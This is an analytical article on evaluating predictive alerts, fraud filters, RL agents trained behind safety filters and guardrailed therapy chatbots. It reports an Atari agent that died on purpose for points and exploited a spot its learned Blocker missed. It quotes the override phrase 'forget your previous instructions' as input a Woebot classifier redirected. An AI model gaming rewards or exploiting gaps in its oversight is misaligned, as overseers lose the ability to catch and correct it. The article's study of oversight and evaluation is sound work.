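Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, worry that clinicians will lose trust in such an alert and stop using it. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow its recommendations, because falling accuracy alongside high adherence could be a sign of success. But high adherence doesn't show that the alert works, because the right-hand column would be the same if the flagged patients had only a 15% risk to begin with and their treatment did nothing.

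Retraining the model is a common response to falling accuracy, but here it can harm patients. Suppose the hospital refits the model to the new data and sends an alert whenever the estimated risk exceeds 20%. The refitted model estimates the flagged group's risk at 15%, so the alerts stop. If the treatment also stops, the number of shocks goes back up to 80.

### Models that learn from treated patients

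The same distortion can enter a model before anyone deploys it, because doctors were already treating the patients in its training data. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but they had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed that care.

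Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, invented a disease called SyntheticFlu to see how large the distortion can be. Half of its patients tend to develop a rising temperature and the other half a rising white blood cell count, and either can kill. Dyagilev and Saria trained logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on 1,000 simulated patients to predict death within the next ten time steps, then tested it on another 1,000.

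When neither the training patients nor the test patients were treated, the model's AUC was 0.974. When training patients with a severe temperature had a 10% chance of treatment and test patients had none, the AUC fell only to 0.963, but at a 30% chance it fell to 0.769. When the test patients were treated for high white cell counts instead of temperature, the AUC fell to 0.510, barely better than guessing. The model had learned to underestimate the risk from fever because treatment had saved many of the feverish patients in the training data.

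Dyagilev and Saria instead train on comparisons of which of two patient states is more severe. These comparisons don't depend on what happened to the patient later. Their scores kept an AUC of at least 0.973 in all five scenarios, but the toy disease suits this method because a higher reading always means a sicker patient. The score also ranks patients by severity without giving a probability, so it can't provide an unprotected failure rate.

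Leaving treated patients out of the data, a seemingly easier fix, can bias the predictions because untreated patients usually differ from treated ones. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with a heart-disease model from New Zealand. For one hypothetical woman, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. People who take the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't include. That history, rather than the medication, probably explains the higher risk.

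A better correction gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If patients with a certain profile had a 90% chance of treatment, each one who went untreated stands in for ten. This is called inverse-probability weighting because the weight is one divided by the chance of going untreated. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated patients. In the main scenario, half received a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome, and high-risk patients were more likely to get it. Dropping the treated patients gave correct accuracy figures only when treatment was random. Weighting also worked when treatment depended moderately on risk, but it failed when some kinds of patient were almost always treated, or when something missing from the data affected both treatment and outcome.

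Many hospitals create the first of these problems through the way they assign treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that hospitals often use a fixed rule, such as treating everyone above a certain risk score. If every flagged patient in the earlier table receives treatment, there are no untreated flagged patients to weight.

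### Accuracy that survives harmful decisions

A prediction can also cause the event it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The hospital withholds ECMO, the patient dies, and the model appears to have been right. After years of such decisions, a retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance.

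So a stable AUC isn't reassuring either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Suppose the hospital now treats only high-risk patients. A fall in AUC means the new policy helped if the hospital used to treat no one, as in the sepsis table, but it means that withdrawing treatment harmed low-risk patients if the hospital used to treat everyone.

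A model is well calibrated when events happen about as often as it predicts. The paper also shows that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated on past data and stays so after doctors start using it has changed nothing. If it predicts a 60% risk and 60% of the flagged patients still go into shock, the alert hasn't helped them.

### Testing an alert before anyone sees it

In a silent-mode trial, the system makes predictions about current patients, but nobody involved in their care sees the predictions. The researchers store each prediction and later compare it with what happened. For the sepsis alert, a silent trial would produce the middle column of the table, where 60 of the 100 flagged patients go into shock.

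That column shows the failure rate with ordinary care and the alert off, not the risk without any treatment. Doctors in a silent trial still examine patients and treat those who look ill. If they spot 30 of the flagged patients on their own and prevent shock in 15 of them, the trial can't distinguish those 15 from false alarms. It also doesn't show how clinicians will respond to the alert once they see it.

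Suppose a company silently tests a new payment filter while the old one is still blocking payments. It can record that the new filter would have accepted a payment that the old one blocked, but it never learns whether that payment was fraudulent.

To find out whether an alert helps patients, a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not. This keeps a nurse from seeing alerts for one patient but not for the next. Such trials can be expensive and take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed.

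The control group of a randomized trial also gives an unbiased measure of the model's accuracy without the intervention. Chen and colleagues show how to use the treated group as well, by reweighting its patients to resemble those who would or wouldn't have had the event without treatment. Averaging the two groups' accuracy can favor the wrong model, because a model appears more accurate if it gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps least. The reweighting relies on estimates of each patient's untreated risk or response to treatment, and poor estimates could bring back some of the bias.

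### Taking a treatment away from people who use it

Drug researchers use randomised withdrawal trials to measure what happens when protection stops. They randomly assign patients who are already taking a drug, often only those who have done well on it, to continue or to switch to a placebo. If 35 of 100 patients on the placebo relapse, compared with 10 of 100 who keep taking the drug, then continuing the drug prevents about 25 relapses per 100 patients over the length of the trial.

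The 35% is a relapse rate after withdrawal, which may differ from the rate in patients who never took the drug. The benefits of some drugs last for weeks after the final dose, which makes stopping look safer at first. Stopping other drugs causes withdrawal symptoms that doctors can mistake for a relapse. If the trial includes only patients who did well on the drug, its results don't apply to everyone who might start it.

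A hospital that has used a sepsis alert for a year could adapt the design by switching the alert off in randomly chosen wards. Nurses may have come to rely on the alert, like chatbot users who have learned to trust a filter, so shock could be more common among flagged patients in those wards than the 60 per 100 seen in the silent trial. The rate in those wards is the relevant one for estimating the effect of a server failure next week.

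### Letting a known share of suspicious payments through

In his talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains how Stripe, a payments company, can evaluate its fraud filter by adding a little randomness to the filter's decisions. The company still blocks most flagged payments, but it lets a small random share through and waits to see which of those turn out to be fraudulent.

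Suppose a filter processes a million payments and flags 20,000. The company lets each flagged payment through with a 5% chance, so about 1,000 go through, and 300 of these prove fraudulent. Each observed fraud had a 1-in-20 chance of going through, so it counts as 20. The estimate for the whole flagged group is 300 × 20, or 6,000 frauds. In general, the estimated number of frauds is

$$\hat F = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

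where the sum covers the payments that went through, *yᵢ* is 1 if payment *i* was fraudulent and 0 if not, and *pᵢ* was its chance of going through. A fraudulent payment adds 1/*pᵢ* with probability *pᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. This is the same weighting that Pajouheshnia and colleagues tested, except that the company sets the probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them.

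The 980,000 payments that the filter didn't flag all went through, and 2,000 of them were fraudulent. The company would therefore have had about 8,000 frauds (0.8% of payments) with the filter off and 2,000 (0.2%) with it fully on, so the miss rate is 25%. The test also shows that about 14,000 of the 20,000 flagged payments were legitimate, which the company couldn't have learned from blocked payments alone.

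Letting fewer payments through costs less but gives a less precise estimate of the number of frauds among flagged payments. If every flagged payment has the same chance *p* of being let through, the standard error of the estimate is √(*F*(1 − *p*)/*p*), where *F* is the true number of frauds. The following table shows the results if *F* is 6,000 and each fraud costs $100.

| Share let through | Weight per fraud | Frauds let through | Money lost | 95% margin around 6,000 |
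|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | $6,000 | ±1,510 |
| 5% | 20 | 300 | $30,000 | ±660 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,200 | $120,000 | ±300 |

In the 5% test, the estimated fraud rate without the filter ranges from about 0.73% to 0.87%. Roughly halving this range requires letting through four times as many frauds, which quadruples the loss. The legitimate payments let through offset a little of the loss. If the company earns $5 on each, the 700 in this test bring in $3,500.

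The company can let some payments through more often than others, as long as it records each payment's chance of going through. But if it lets its most suspicious payments through only one time in 1,000, it must count each fraud among them as 1,000, so one extra fraud raises the estimate by 1,000. The estimate also omits payments that the company always blocks. If it always blocks 500 of the flagged payments because they are very large, the true total could be up to 500 higher than the estimate.

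Fraudsters can also exploit the randomness. At a 5% rate, someone who retries a blocked payment 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company can prevent this by making one random choice per card, so every retry gets the same result. The estimate also covers only the fraud that people attempt while the filter is on. If the company switched the filter off and criminals noticed, they would probably try more often, and the fraud rate could rise well above 0.8%.

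Randomly released payments also help to train the next filter. Manapat notes that if the current filter catches some kinds of fraud better than others, a new one trained on the payments that get through will be biased toward the kinds the current one tends to miss. Weighting the released payments restores to the training data the kinds that the current filter usually blocks. A company starting with few examples might release more payments at first and fewer later. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* supports that approach in a simplified setting that ignores differences between individuals, where the best policy becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

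### Cases that nobody let through

Lending, hiring and bail decisions also leave some outcomes unobserved, as blocked payments do. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names this difficulty after labels, the recorded outcomes used to train and test a model. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if that defendant is free before trial. Judges choose whom to release, partly on impressions that don't appear in the data, so the released defendants aren't a random sample.

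Judges don't always decide directly whether a defendant stays in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail that a defendant can't pay, so some people are held because of their finances.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It also assumes that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix.

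1. Take the most lenient judge, who releases 90 of 100 defendants. Of those released, 18 miss a hearing.
2. Have the algorithm rank the 90 by risk and "detain" the 20 it considers riskiest. The records show that 10 of those 20 missed a hearing, so the algorithm's version would have had 70 releases and 8 missed hearings.
3. Compare this with a stricter judge who also releases 70 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom miss a hearing.

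With these invented figures, the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the algorithm chooses whom to detain from among people who were released. The method can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, or show what the ten people that judge kept in jail would have done if released.

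D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same limit from his experience with a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject a loan that the human loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officers refused and the model would have approved. Outcomes from a randomised trial of two human-run lending policies can narrow the range of possible results for a model that has not yet made lending decisions, but they don't show whether applicants refused under both policies would have repaid.

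For those applicants, some researchers substitute the experts' judgment for the missing outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one such method, which records a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers would consistently reject a case. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it can't test whether the experts are too strict, because it assumes they are right.

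Ignoring the missing cases can be worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted people leaves it arbitrarily far from the model that training on everyone's outcomes would produce.

### When withholding is acceptable

Randomly letting some flagged payments through is a suitable way to test a filter for ordinary card fraud, because the company can cap its losses in advance and refund cardholders. Cardholders still have to deal with unexpected charges, and the company shouldn't pass the losses on to merchants who never agreed to the test. It also can't release payments that the law requires it to block.

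The same procedure would be hard to defend for a sepsis alert that already has good evidence behind it. To observe 300 cases of shock, matching the company's 300 frauds, the hospital would have to hide the alert for about 500 flagged patients. With treatment, only 75 of those patients would have gone into shock, so hiding the alert would lead to 225 avoidable cases. A refund could not make up for that harm. Trials of therapy chatbots with suicidal users face the same objection.

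Withholding an alert is easier to justify before anyone knows whether it helps, because patients in the control group get the care they would have had anyway, and the alert might harm patients by prompting unnecessary treatment. A hospital group that intends to install the alert everywhere can also randomise the order in which its hospitals receive it and use those still waiting as controls. In either design, an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

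When only some treatment decisions are uncertain, a hospital can limit the experiment to those. It might randomise treatment for patients just above the alert threshold, where doctors disagree about the value of treating, and treat everyone at higher risk. This measures the risk without treatment only near the threshold, but that may be enough to decide whether to move the threshold.

Sometimes another test can reveal the missing outcome without exposing anyone to harm. Chen and colleagues used data on 15,806 urinary tract infections for which laboratories had tested the bacteria against several antibiotics, including ones the patient never took. Doctors could see which drugs the bacteria resisted without giving patients a drug that wouldn't work. Similarly, a payment company can ask cardholders whether they attempted a blocked payment. Some won't reply and a few will lie, but calling them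 costs much less than letting the fraud through.

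## Learning agents trained behind a safety filter

Robots and game-playing programs that learn behind a safeguard get no data on what the actions it blocks would have led to, just as a blocked payment leaves no outcome for the next fraud filter to learn from. This gap can affect how they behave. Some learn to rely on the safeguard so heavily that, once it is off, they fail more often than if they had never had it.

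Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a drone's control program, by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward for the results. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward.

A drone that learns by trial and error can crash many times, so researchers often put a safety filter, or shield, between the agent and the world. The filter checks each action the agent proposes and overrides any it can't confirm as safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, which substitutes a random safe action or a fallback, from projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. It also describes masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

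### How an agent comes to depend on the filter

Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe. In a simple case, *h* is the robot's distance from the nearest wall, and the filter enforces

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so the robot can approach the wall no faster than α*h*. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 meters from the wall can approach at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot 0.2 meters away at up to 0.2.

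Suppose the agent proposes 3 meters per second when the robot is 0.2 meters from the wall, and the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 meters per second. The filter would also cut 1 meter per second to 0.2, so both proposals earn the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer the slower one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) explain in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that it can lead a training algorithm to overvalue unsafe actions, because the algorithm attributes the results of the filter's corrections to them.

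The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data. Once the filter is off, one bad action can put the robot in a situation it never encountered in training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task without learning by trial and error how to avoid danger, but this is a benefit only while the shield is on.

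### What the agent learns from a correction

How much an agent depends on the filter is partly determined by how the training algorithm records the filter's changes. When the filter reduces a speed from 3 meters per second to 0.2, the algorithm can record the event in several ways.

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | 3 m/s | Reward for moving at 0.2 m/s | Proposing 3 m/s near a wall works well |
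| Penalty | 3 m/s | The same reward minus a penalty | Avoid proposing 3 m/s near a wall |
| Replacement recorded as the agent's own choice | 0.2 m/s | Reward for moving at 0.2 m/s | Moving at 0.2 m/s works well; nothing direct about 3 m/s |

An algorithm can also record both the penalized proposal and the replacement. Recording the replacement suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that the agent's current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms are designed to learn from the current policy's own choices, so a substituted action can distort their updates.

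Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Penalties produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the penalized agents earned more reward than the average agent trained without a filter. Recording the filter's replacement action as the agent's own choice seemed to help only with projection, and it lowered performance when the filter substituted random safe actions.

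Methods for training real robots treat human takeovers in similar ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover starts, and another that adds the person's corrective actions to the robot's training examples.

Some agents need less correction from the filter as they train. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less as the agent improved. A low correction rate is encouraging, but it measures only how often the agent attempts unsafe actions in situations that the filter allows to arise. A low rate per step can also add up to a high failure rate over a whole run. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing an unsafe action at each step, independent of the other steps, about 22% of 250-step flights will contain at least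 one unsafe proposal.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an early study, used a person as the filter while agents learned to play three Atari games. The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked actions about to cause a catastrophe, and penalized the agent for proposing them. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

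The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, versus 0.005 for an agent without oversight. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents that kept receiving penalties after the blocking stopped. Their catastrophe rates fell but never seemed to reach zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted the blocked attempts of an agent that had mastered Pong. It still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When they stopped further learning, the rate fell to about once in 330 games, and it fell to zero when the agent also always took its top-rated action. They concluded that once the agent rarely tried the catastrophic action, continued training made it forget what it had learned about the penalty. The probability it gave to that action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Two copies of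 the agent saved slightly apart could therefore have very different failure rates when tested without the filter.

Attempts are a good guide to failures without the filter in this study because the researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Most blocked actions would have caused a catastrophe immediately if allowed. Attempts are a less reliable guide when a car enters a bend too fast, since whether it crashes depends on what the agent does next.

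An early version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well until the agent had played 16 million frames. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, and it had found a place at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognize the danger. A safety test at 15 million frames would have missed this failure. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

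Human oversight also takes more time as agents improve. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was an example, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was an example. Collecting 120 at that rate would take about 110 days.

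In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields automatically from formal safety rules and an approximate model of the environment. Their shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario, and usually learned better. Results like these helped make the case for training with a shield, but they don't show how a shielded agent would behave if its shield were removed.

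### Switching the filter in training and in testing

To measure dependence, researchers can train one agent with the filter and another without it, then test each agent both ways.

| | Filter off in testing | Filter on in testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter off in training** | How safely an agent behaves after learning from its own mistakes | How well the filter protects an agent that never adapted to it |
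| **Filter on in training** | How the agent behaves if its filter fails | How the complete system performs |

Testing a filter-trained agent with the filter off is a withdrawal test, like those in the drug trials described earlier. Researchers can run identical copies of the agent with and without the filter, so they don't need to randomize subjects into separate groups.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, provide all four results for a simulated drone flying a figure eight. The drone earns up to one point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The average scores were:

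| | Filter off in testing | Filter on in testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter off in training** | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| **Filter on in training** | 31.2 | 214.1 |

With the filter on, the agent trained behind it scores 14 points higher than the agent trained without it. When the filter is switched off, the first agent's score falls by 183 points and the second's rises by 22. The difference between these changes, about 205 points, is a measure of the first agent's dependence on the filter.

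The filter-trained agent also received a small penalty for each correction and started every training flight from a safe position, so the filter may not account for all 205 points. The scores measure how well the drone follows the path, not how safely it flies. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. In tests, every version stayed within the limits with the filter on and broke them with it off.

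Raising the penalty for corrections tenfold eliminated the drop in average score when the filter was turned off. The agent averaged 210.7 with or without it. But without the filter, its scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14, and it still broke the safety limits. A tester who looked only at average scores would have missed both problems.

The top-right cell is useful for testing the filter itself, because an agent that never adapted to it may propose many unsafe actions. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested a range of filters with ten unsafe driving policies. Among the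 decentralized filters, only those with a backup maneuver prevented every collision. Each filter had 60 runs, so by the rule of three, a filter with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to 5% of runs.

Adding a filter after training can also hurt performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that an agent trained without the filter may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it, while an agent trained with the filter learns a nearly optimal strategy within the filter's limits.

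### Training agents to work without the filter

Researchers have recently tried to keep training safe without leaving the agent dependent on the safety filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, then tested it in 1,000 new environments.

| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
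| Neither filter nor safety penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter failed in 1.2% of environments with the filter on and in 61.3% with it off. Without the filter, it did worse than an agent trained with no extra protection, probably because the unprotected agent had collided with obstacles in training and lost reward for it.

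Most of the improvement in tests without the filter came from the penalty. The 0.8-point gap between the last two agents is too small to mean much in 1,000 tests. The filter's clearest advantage was preventing unsafe actions during training. Training with it also seems to have helped when Yang and colleagues added noise to the robot's movements. In those tests, the success rate without a filter was 91.7% for the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty, and 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

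Penalties work less well for teams of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams with the CBF-RL method, then switched off the filter. Robots that sensed only their surroundings collided in up to 44% of episodes. Agents trained by a standard algorithm with the filter on and nothing to reduce their dependence on it collided in 98%.

The paper's own method has two parts. The agent learns only from the safe actions that the robots carried out, so the algorithm never credits an unsafe proposal with a safe result. A computer also generates artificial near-collisions and runs the filter on each one, and the agent learns to imitate the filter's responses, so no robot has to come close to crashing. With only local sensing, agents trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes run without the filter. The episodes cover six set-ups with 300 each, so the 95% upper bound on the collision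 rate in any one set-up is about 1%. Versions that observed the whole scene still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded set-up.

The paper also proves a limit on how far a robot that imitates the filter imperfectly can cross the safety margin around an obstacle. If the robot never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than ν, it can't cross the margin by more than ν/α. With α at 1 per second and ν at 0.05 meters per second, that is 5 centimeters. At that point the filter would require the robot to back away at 0.05 meters per second, so an error of the same size would leave it standing still. The proof assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Deriving a limit on the probability of a collision from this result also requires the artificial situations to cover those that the robots reach without the filter.

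An older approach removes the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that switching the filter off suddenly leaves the agent too reliant on it, and proposes applying it with a probability that falls over time. As with randomly released payments, some unsafe actions take effect, so the method suits only settings where those failures are tolerable.

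### When the filter never comes off

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that agents can become dependent on the filter, but say this isn't a problem if the filter stays on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment so that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. If a filter stops every unsafe action and nobody can remove it, the agent's failure rate without the filter describes a configuration that will never be used.

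That argument is sound, but it requires the filter's model to cover everything about the real system that matters for safety. For their flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far the drone's motion departed from the model's predictions. The largest error was 0.127, but they treated the biggest errors as outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.052. A strict guarantee would have to cover the outliers too. Learned filters have a similar weakness. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for a perfect filter but notes that its own learned filter only approximates one, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the deployed controller.

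The robot must also start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. A robot that needs time to brake may already be moving too fast, and in that case the filter used by Gadipudi and colleagues permits some violation of its limits. The definition of "unsafe" must also include the harms people care about. Krasowski and colleagues note that many guarantees leave out unavoidable violations caused by others, so a "safe" car could still be in a crash.

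Finally, the filter has to finish its computation in time at every step. In Gadipudi and colleagues' study, the central filter for a team of 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and the number of constraints it must check grows with the square of the team's size. Yang and colleagues want to do without a filter on humanoid robots partly because the robots have limited computing power and noisy sensor readings.

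Even rare outages matter if an agent depends heavily on its filter. In the CBF-RL test, if the filter were off in 2% of runs, the agent trained with only the filter would fail 2.4% of the time instead of 1.2%. The same outages would raise the failure rate of the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty only from 1.0% to about 1.1%.

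## Therapy chatbots tested under guardrails and human watch

Trials of therapy chatbots run with the safeguards on, because turning them off could harm participants with depression, whereas a simulated drone can crash with its filter off without hurting anyone. Developers usually call these safeguards guardrails. Some trials also have clinicians read the conversations, and several exclude the people most likely to be in danger.

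### The Woebot trial

Woebot is an app that guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and question distorted thoughts. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, started a two-week randomised trial of a version in which OpenAI language models wrote the replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, report results for 160 adults, of whom 81 used the generative version and 79 used an older version that follows fixed rules.

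Several safeguards stood between the participants and the language model, and each one kept something out of the results.

| Safeguard | What it did | What the trial couldn't show as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of volunteers | Kept out people with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year | How the chatbot responds to the people at highest risk |
| Concerning-language classifier | Withheld messages about harming oneself or others from the model, and offered helplines | How the model would have answered those messages |
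| Topic classifier | Redirected off-topic messages, including commands such as "forget your previous instructions" | Whether users could have talked the model out of its role |
| Rules in the prompt | Told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language | How often the model would do these things without the rules |
| Microsoft's content filter | Screened prompts and replies for hate, sexual violence and self-harm | What the model would have said without the filter |
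| Output checks | Rejected replies with a banned word or the wrong format | How often the model wrote such replies |

After the trial, two staff members read each of the 2,207 model-generated replies, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. None of the replies failed the review, meaning that none gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

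The reviewers did mark four replies as undesired. Three were in Spanish, all sent in a single session to one user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth case, a user said only that they felt "hungover", and the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply passed because it broke none of the four rules, although a therapist would probably object to it. The paper's limitations section calls the three Spanish replies guardrail breaks, so the count of zero depends on which definition the reader accepts.

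### What 2,207 clean replies establish

By the rule of three, no failures in 2,207 replies puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.14% per reply if the replies are independent. They probably aren't, because only 81 people received them, about 27 each, and one user can easily account for most of the problems, as happened with the Spanish replies. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between replies to the same person, the 2,207 replies count as about 610, and the bound rises to 0.5%. None of the 81 users met a failure, so the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would meet one over two weeks is about 3.7%.

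All these bounds describe the filtered system and the people who passed the screening. A bound for the model without its output filters depends on the filters' miss rate, which the trial didn't measure. If the filters miss half of the bad replies, the 0.14% bound becomes 0.27%, and if they miss 2%, it becomes 6.8%. The paper also doesn't report how many replies the filters blocked.

The concerning-language classifier creates a harder problem, because it acted before the model had written anything. Twenty of the 81 users sent at least one message that it flagged. If the model had answered one such message from each of them and failed every time, the failure rate would still be only 0.9% of replies, but a quarter of the users would have received a bad reply when they might have been in danger. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to that worst case. A rate per reply can make this risk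 look small because most messages in a therapy app are routine.

The trial can't show what the guardrails contributed, because no group used the generative version with any guardrail off. Campellone and colleagues chose a rules-based version for the comparison group to isolate the effect of generative AI, and they gave both groups the same concerning-language classifier. The comparison can show, for example, that the generative version correctly reflected users' problems 98% of the time, while the rules-based version did so 69% of the time. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study" to find out how much each layer matters. That would be an ablation, and for some of the layers it would be very hard to justify with real patients.

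### Staff who corrected Therabot after it replied

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave their chatbot, Therabot, much more freedom. Their trial, published in NEJM AI in 2025, randomly assigned 106 adults to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those assigned to Therabot could chat with it whenever they liked and received daily prompts for the first four weeks. If Therabot detected signs of a crisis, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

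Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after participants had received them. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that staff contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice. Staff stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts.

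Because the staff acted after Therabot replied, they didn't hide its mistakes the way Woebot's filters could. The 13 corrections are a count of bad replies that reached people. But the staff did change what happened afterward, so nobody knows whether a participant would have followed the medical advice without the correction, or what would have happened in the 15 safety cases if no one had called. Those 15 cases aren't necessarily errors by Therabot, since a participant can mention suicide however well the chatbot behaves.

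In a summary, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health team behind *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot, sending an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 messages, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, assuming one reply per message. At the same error rate, Woebot's 2,207 replies would have contained about one failure on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. The two trials counted different things, but Woebot's perfect score is not good evidence that it was safer than Therabot.

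Among Therabot users diagnosed with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%. This result also reflects the combined work of the chatbot and its staff. Heinz told Dartmouth's news service that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team has to be able to intervene, possibly right away.

### Pilots with lighter supervision

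Other studies have used less supervision, which makes a lack of reported problems harder to interpret. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral*, combined four weekly group therapy sessions with a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nineteen Romanian university students with mild or moderate symptoms started the program, 17 finished it, and nobody flagged a conversation as inappropriate.

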